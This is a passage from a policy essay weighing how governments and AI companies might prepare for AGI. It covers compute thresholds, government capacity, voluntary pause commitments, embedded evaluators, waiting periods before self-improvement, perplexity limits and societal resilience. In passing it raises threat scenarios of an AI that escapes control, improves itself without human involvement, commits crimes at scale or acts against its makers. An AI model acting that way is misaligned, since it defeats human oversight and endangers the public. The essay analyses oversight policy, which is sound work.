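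The American federal threshold didn't last long enough to have this problem. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce Department proposed a lasting rule. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposed rule lapsed.

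If AGI comes in 2027, today's regulatory thresholds will probably still cover the companies that build it. By 2045 they will be meaningless unless somebody has updated them many times. They would also work poorly if AGI were a team of small models, each below the threshold. The European act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and Winter and Bullock point out that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 try to settle this with another threshold, based on whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

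The usual remedy is to let a regulator change the threshold. The European Commission can do this, while in California a state department recommends changes and the legislature decides. Winter and Bullock prefer to leave such definitions to regulators, though they accept that this gives unelected officials more power. A mistake does little harm if the threshold only determines who must send in a report. But a threshold that determines which models are legal needs to be right, and nobody has found one that stays right for long.

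### Public capacity

Winter and Bullock would put most of the effort into the government's own ability to act, an approach they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now, while acquiring the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if they ever need to. The argument rests on four assumptions:

- AI might transform society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
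- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with so much military importance will need some government oversight.
- Governments take years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Under the first measures, companies would publish their safety policies and confidentially send more sensitive details to a government agency, and auditors would later check both. Employees could report a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law, as American railway workers already can. SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Governments would also hire staff faster, pay them better, set security standards to stop foreign spies from stealing models, and fund agencies to test those models. One suggestion is a reserve corps of outside experts whom officials could call on in an emergency.

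California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance worldwide. Congress has passed nothing similar. In 2025 it considered barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years without replacing them with a federal law, but the Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99 to 1.

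The AI testing agencies have remained useful so far. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023. It has regular work testing new models, just as the embryo regulator had regular work overseeing IVF. According to Winter and Bullock, it has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart. They want Congress to establish the American agency in law and fund it properly.

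An agency can still lose its independence, and spending more on its upkeep can't prevent that. When Bullock (2026) restated the argument in July, a reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now fire at will. The reader thought this would make it very hard to build an expert staff.

Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on such measures. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify a measure. This reasoning would justify too much, since someone could have made the same case for molecular assemblers in 1986. Capable officials are also scarce, whatever the budget. The case for capacity is better without this argument, because most of the measures are cheap and have uses now.

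Critics could object that the approach suits the industry. It is designed to place almost no burden on AI companies, and Winter and Bullock report that none of them opposed the basic idea of the federal reporting rule. A measure that companies accept can still be useful, because officials would learn things they could use against them later. But a rule that places so little burden on companies can't stop them from doing something dangerous and very profitable.

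The more serious objection is that capacity may come too late. If it takes years to build, and AGI might arrive in 2027, the fourth assumption counts against a plan that governments have barely begun. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Bullock accepts that anyone confident in the benefits of strict regulation will think radical optionality doesn't go far enough.

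General capacity is therefore an excellent preparation for AGI that arrives in 2045 or in a form nobody expected. Its value for 2027 depends on which parts could be ready in time. Legislators could pass a whistleblower law in months, but they can't train a staff that fast, and the 54% break-even point between a specific rule and general capacity holds only if there is a staff.

### Promises by AI companies

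Companies can act faster than legislatures, and several have made conditional promises. A company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and says what safeguards it will have in place before it releases a model with that ability. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes such triggers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with named decision-makers and firm commitments to hold a model back.

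Such a promise needs no forecast, because it takes effect whenever the ability appears. It requires little of a company until then, so it is easy to make but also hard to keep. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while competitors carried on. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited the decision.

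Kaplan had a decent reason, but it applied equally in 2023, when there were also competitors. Mengesha cites experiments that help explain what happened. In them, players must jointly contribute enough money to avert a disaster. If they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the stakes and want to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. AI companies are in a similar position, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous.

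SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. California can punish a company that breaks a commitment in its framework. But a company may change its framework, including by dropping commitments, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Mengesha proposes a stronger arrangement, a register of possible crises kept by a public authority. No such register exists yet. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Some might also post a bond, which they would lose if the trigger came and they did nothing. Somebody would still have to decide whether the trigger had come, and companies have good reason to avoid binding commitments.

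Anthropic's pledge lasted less than three years, so a promise made today is weak preparation for AGI in 2045. It could matter more if AGI arrives in 2027 and the company that builds it first keeps its word. Promises also work poorly when something unexpected happens. Mengesha notes that current policies have no triggers for a model that escapes but can't improve itself, or for AI agents that commit crimes on a large scale.

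### Evaluators inside the companies

An AI company's promises are worth more if outsiders can check whether it keeps them. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

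These arrangements are voluntary. At the White House on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only a start.

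The evaluators have already been useful. METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came out within weeks of the October announcement, and forecasters revised their dates because of it. No law then in force would have produced that estimate. But the evaluators lack the legal powers of bank examiners, and a company can end a voluntary agreement when it becomes embarrassing. Six people also can't follow everything in a company where AI writes most of the code.

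Evaluators are already in place, which would be a great advantage if AGI arrived in 2027. They may also notice a danger that no legislator thought to define. Their inspections will probably continue until 2045 only if a law requires them. Even then, they would miss an AGI built by a company or government that nobody was inspecting.

### Limits on the pace

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies published plans for slowing AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose its benefits. But he thinks companies need to slow down enough to build it safely.

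*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the essay's five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its training or release. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The last two principles would set a limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement and place some control on how fast abilities advance across the industry.

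One way to limit self-improvement is to require a company to wait before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The effect of the wait adjusts to the danger, so legislators wouldn't have to predict how much a new model will speed up research. If the new model would make research a fraction *g* faster than the old one did, a company that waits *d* days loses *g* × *d* days of progress at the old pace. With a 90-day wait, it loses nine days if the new model would add only 10%, and all 90 if the model would double the pace.

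The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, which it may lengthen later. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It has thus accepted some unilateral delay only nine months after dropping its commitments to pause, but it decides whether to delay and for how long.

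According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggest using perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model that is as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the model's loss, so a better model has a lower score.

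Perplexity avoids the main fault of compute thresholds, because a more efficient training method lowers a model's score even if it uses less computation. But, like loss, perplexity leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also objects that it is easy to game. A company could stop pretraining just above the limit and then spend far more on reinforcement learning, so the rule might change how companies build powerful AI without slowing them down. There is also no obvious human level to measure from. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that language models were already much better than people at predicting the next word.

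*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's plan outside Anthropic as chilly. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The charge is plausible for parts of the plan. Anthropic can easily afford testing and evaluators, while a new competitor might struggle to, and a company near the front of AI development has reasons to like rules that keep every developer at the same speed.

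It fits the waiting period less well. The company with the strongest model has the most to lose from waiting to use it, and its rivals could catch up in the meantime. Fusion companies also lobbied for rules that suited them, and those rules still had a sound basis in physics. Whether a measure would bind its proposer is a better test than who proposed it, but Anthropic's choice of 14 days makes that test harder to apply.

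If AGI is close, a waiting period could help in 2027, because Congress could write it in a few pages and evaluators already in place at some companies could check compliance. If AGI comes later, the waiting period might do nothing until 2045 and cost little. Relying on perplexity is much more of a gamble, since it assumes that AGI will come from models trained to predict text.

### Making society harder to damage

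All these measures are meant to prevent a dangerous AI or slow its arrival, and prevention sometimes fails. A safeguard that works 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 independent attempts. Mengesha complains that companies' safety policies cover prevention at length but include very little about what anyone would do after it fails.

General resilience means being able to withstand an attack or accident, whatever its source. For example, hospitals keep working backups of their records, engineers fix software flaws before attackers find them, and laboratories watch for new diseases. None of this requires a definition of AGI. People underinvest in resilience because the benefits are spread across society while the costs fall on whoever does the work, so it usually needs public money or a legal requirement.

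AI has made the work on software both easier and more urgent. Anthropic used the delay to its next model to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Winter and Bullock mention that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and that releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. The same ability helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. Even after a flaw is found, repairs can take years to reach everyone, as the move to post-quantum encryption has shown.

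In biology, work on one threat has helped against another. Moderna began testing a covid vaccine in people in March 2020, about two months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. It could move so fast partly because American researchers had already learned how to stabilise a similar protein from the virus that causes MERS. Stocks of equipment were less well maintained. The American government handed out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and largely failed to replace them before covid arrived.

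Mengesha also recommends copying how other fields coordinate in a crisis. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report serious outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear accidents, so nobody has to argue about terms in an emergency. AI has no comparable system. Amodei credits the White House with taking steps toward the nearest equivalent, an incident hotline between the United States and China.

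Resilience keeps its value across arrival dates better than the other preparations here. Engineers can repair software within months, in time for AGI in 2027, though disease monitoring takes longer to set up. By 2045 these defences will have prevented a lot of ordinary crime and flu, and the savings should cover much of their upkeep. They would also help against an unexpected form of AGI, as long as it did damage in familiar ways. They offer little protection against mass unemployment or a government that uses AI to stay in power. They might not be enough against an AI far more capable than its opponents, and Mengesha agrees that prevention should still come first where extinction is possible.

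### The case for binding restriction now

If AGI arrives soon, flexible capacity and better defences may not be ready. A voluntary limit binds only the companies that accept it, and Amodei himself says that one company's defection could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved well. These are the best reasons for restricting AI development by law now, before anyone knows exactly what the law should contain.

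It also uses the argument for keeping options open to support restrictions. Winter and Bullock want to delay strict rules because rules are hard to undo, but if a company builds a system that nobody can control, that may be much harder to undo. Development would then be like clearing a forest before anyone knows what is in it, and a restriction would keep the choice open.

Suppose there is a 35% chance that AGI arrives before governments are ready, and that being unready adds ten percentage points to the chance of an irreversible disaster. Relying on capacity alone would then add 3.5 percentage points of risk. A restriction that delayed AGI until governments were ready would remove that extra risk, but it would still be a mistake if it added more than 3.5 points in some other way, for example by giving the lead to a less careful developer.

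Winter and Bullock reply mainly that AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. They add that powerful AI might itself prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. The last point is weak, because hardly any past technology could have acted against its makers. The first is the most serious. Amodei proposes to address it by combining domestic limits with strict controls on chip exports to China and better security against theft, while seeking an agreement with China on safety. That might preserve a lead long enough for a short delay, but it is a much less convincing answer for a ten-year restriction.

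A binding limit also needs enforcers who can tell whether a company is secretly using its newest model for research, which takes the same expertise that governments lack. Governments would therefore still need to build that expertise, though embedded evaluators could do some of the work while officials learn. The most defensible limit would be narrow, such as a compulsory waiting period together with a power to block training. It would expire after two or three years unless Congress renewed it, like the cloning ban that the American bioethics commission proposed. An expiring limit would do little harm if AGI came in 2045, whereas a permanent ban written around today's models might be badly out of date by then.

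In April, Winter and Bullock thought that neither an international ban on frontier AI development nor a moratorium on building data centres had a realistic chance of becoming law soon. Narrower limits have more support now that Anthropic and OpenAI are both asking for something like them, and Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. Unless Trump changes his mind or enough Republicans join the Democrats to override him, there may be no binding federal limit before January 2029.
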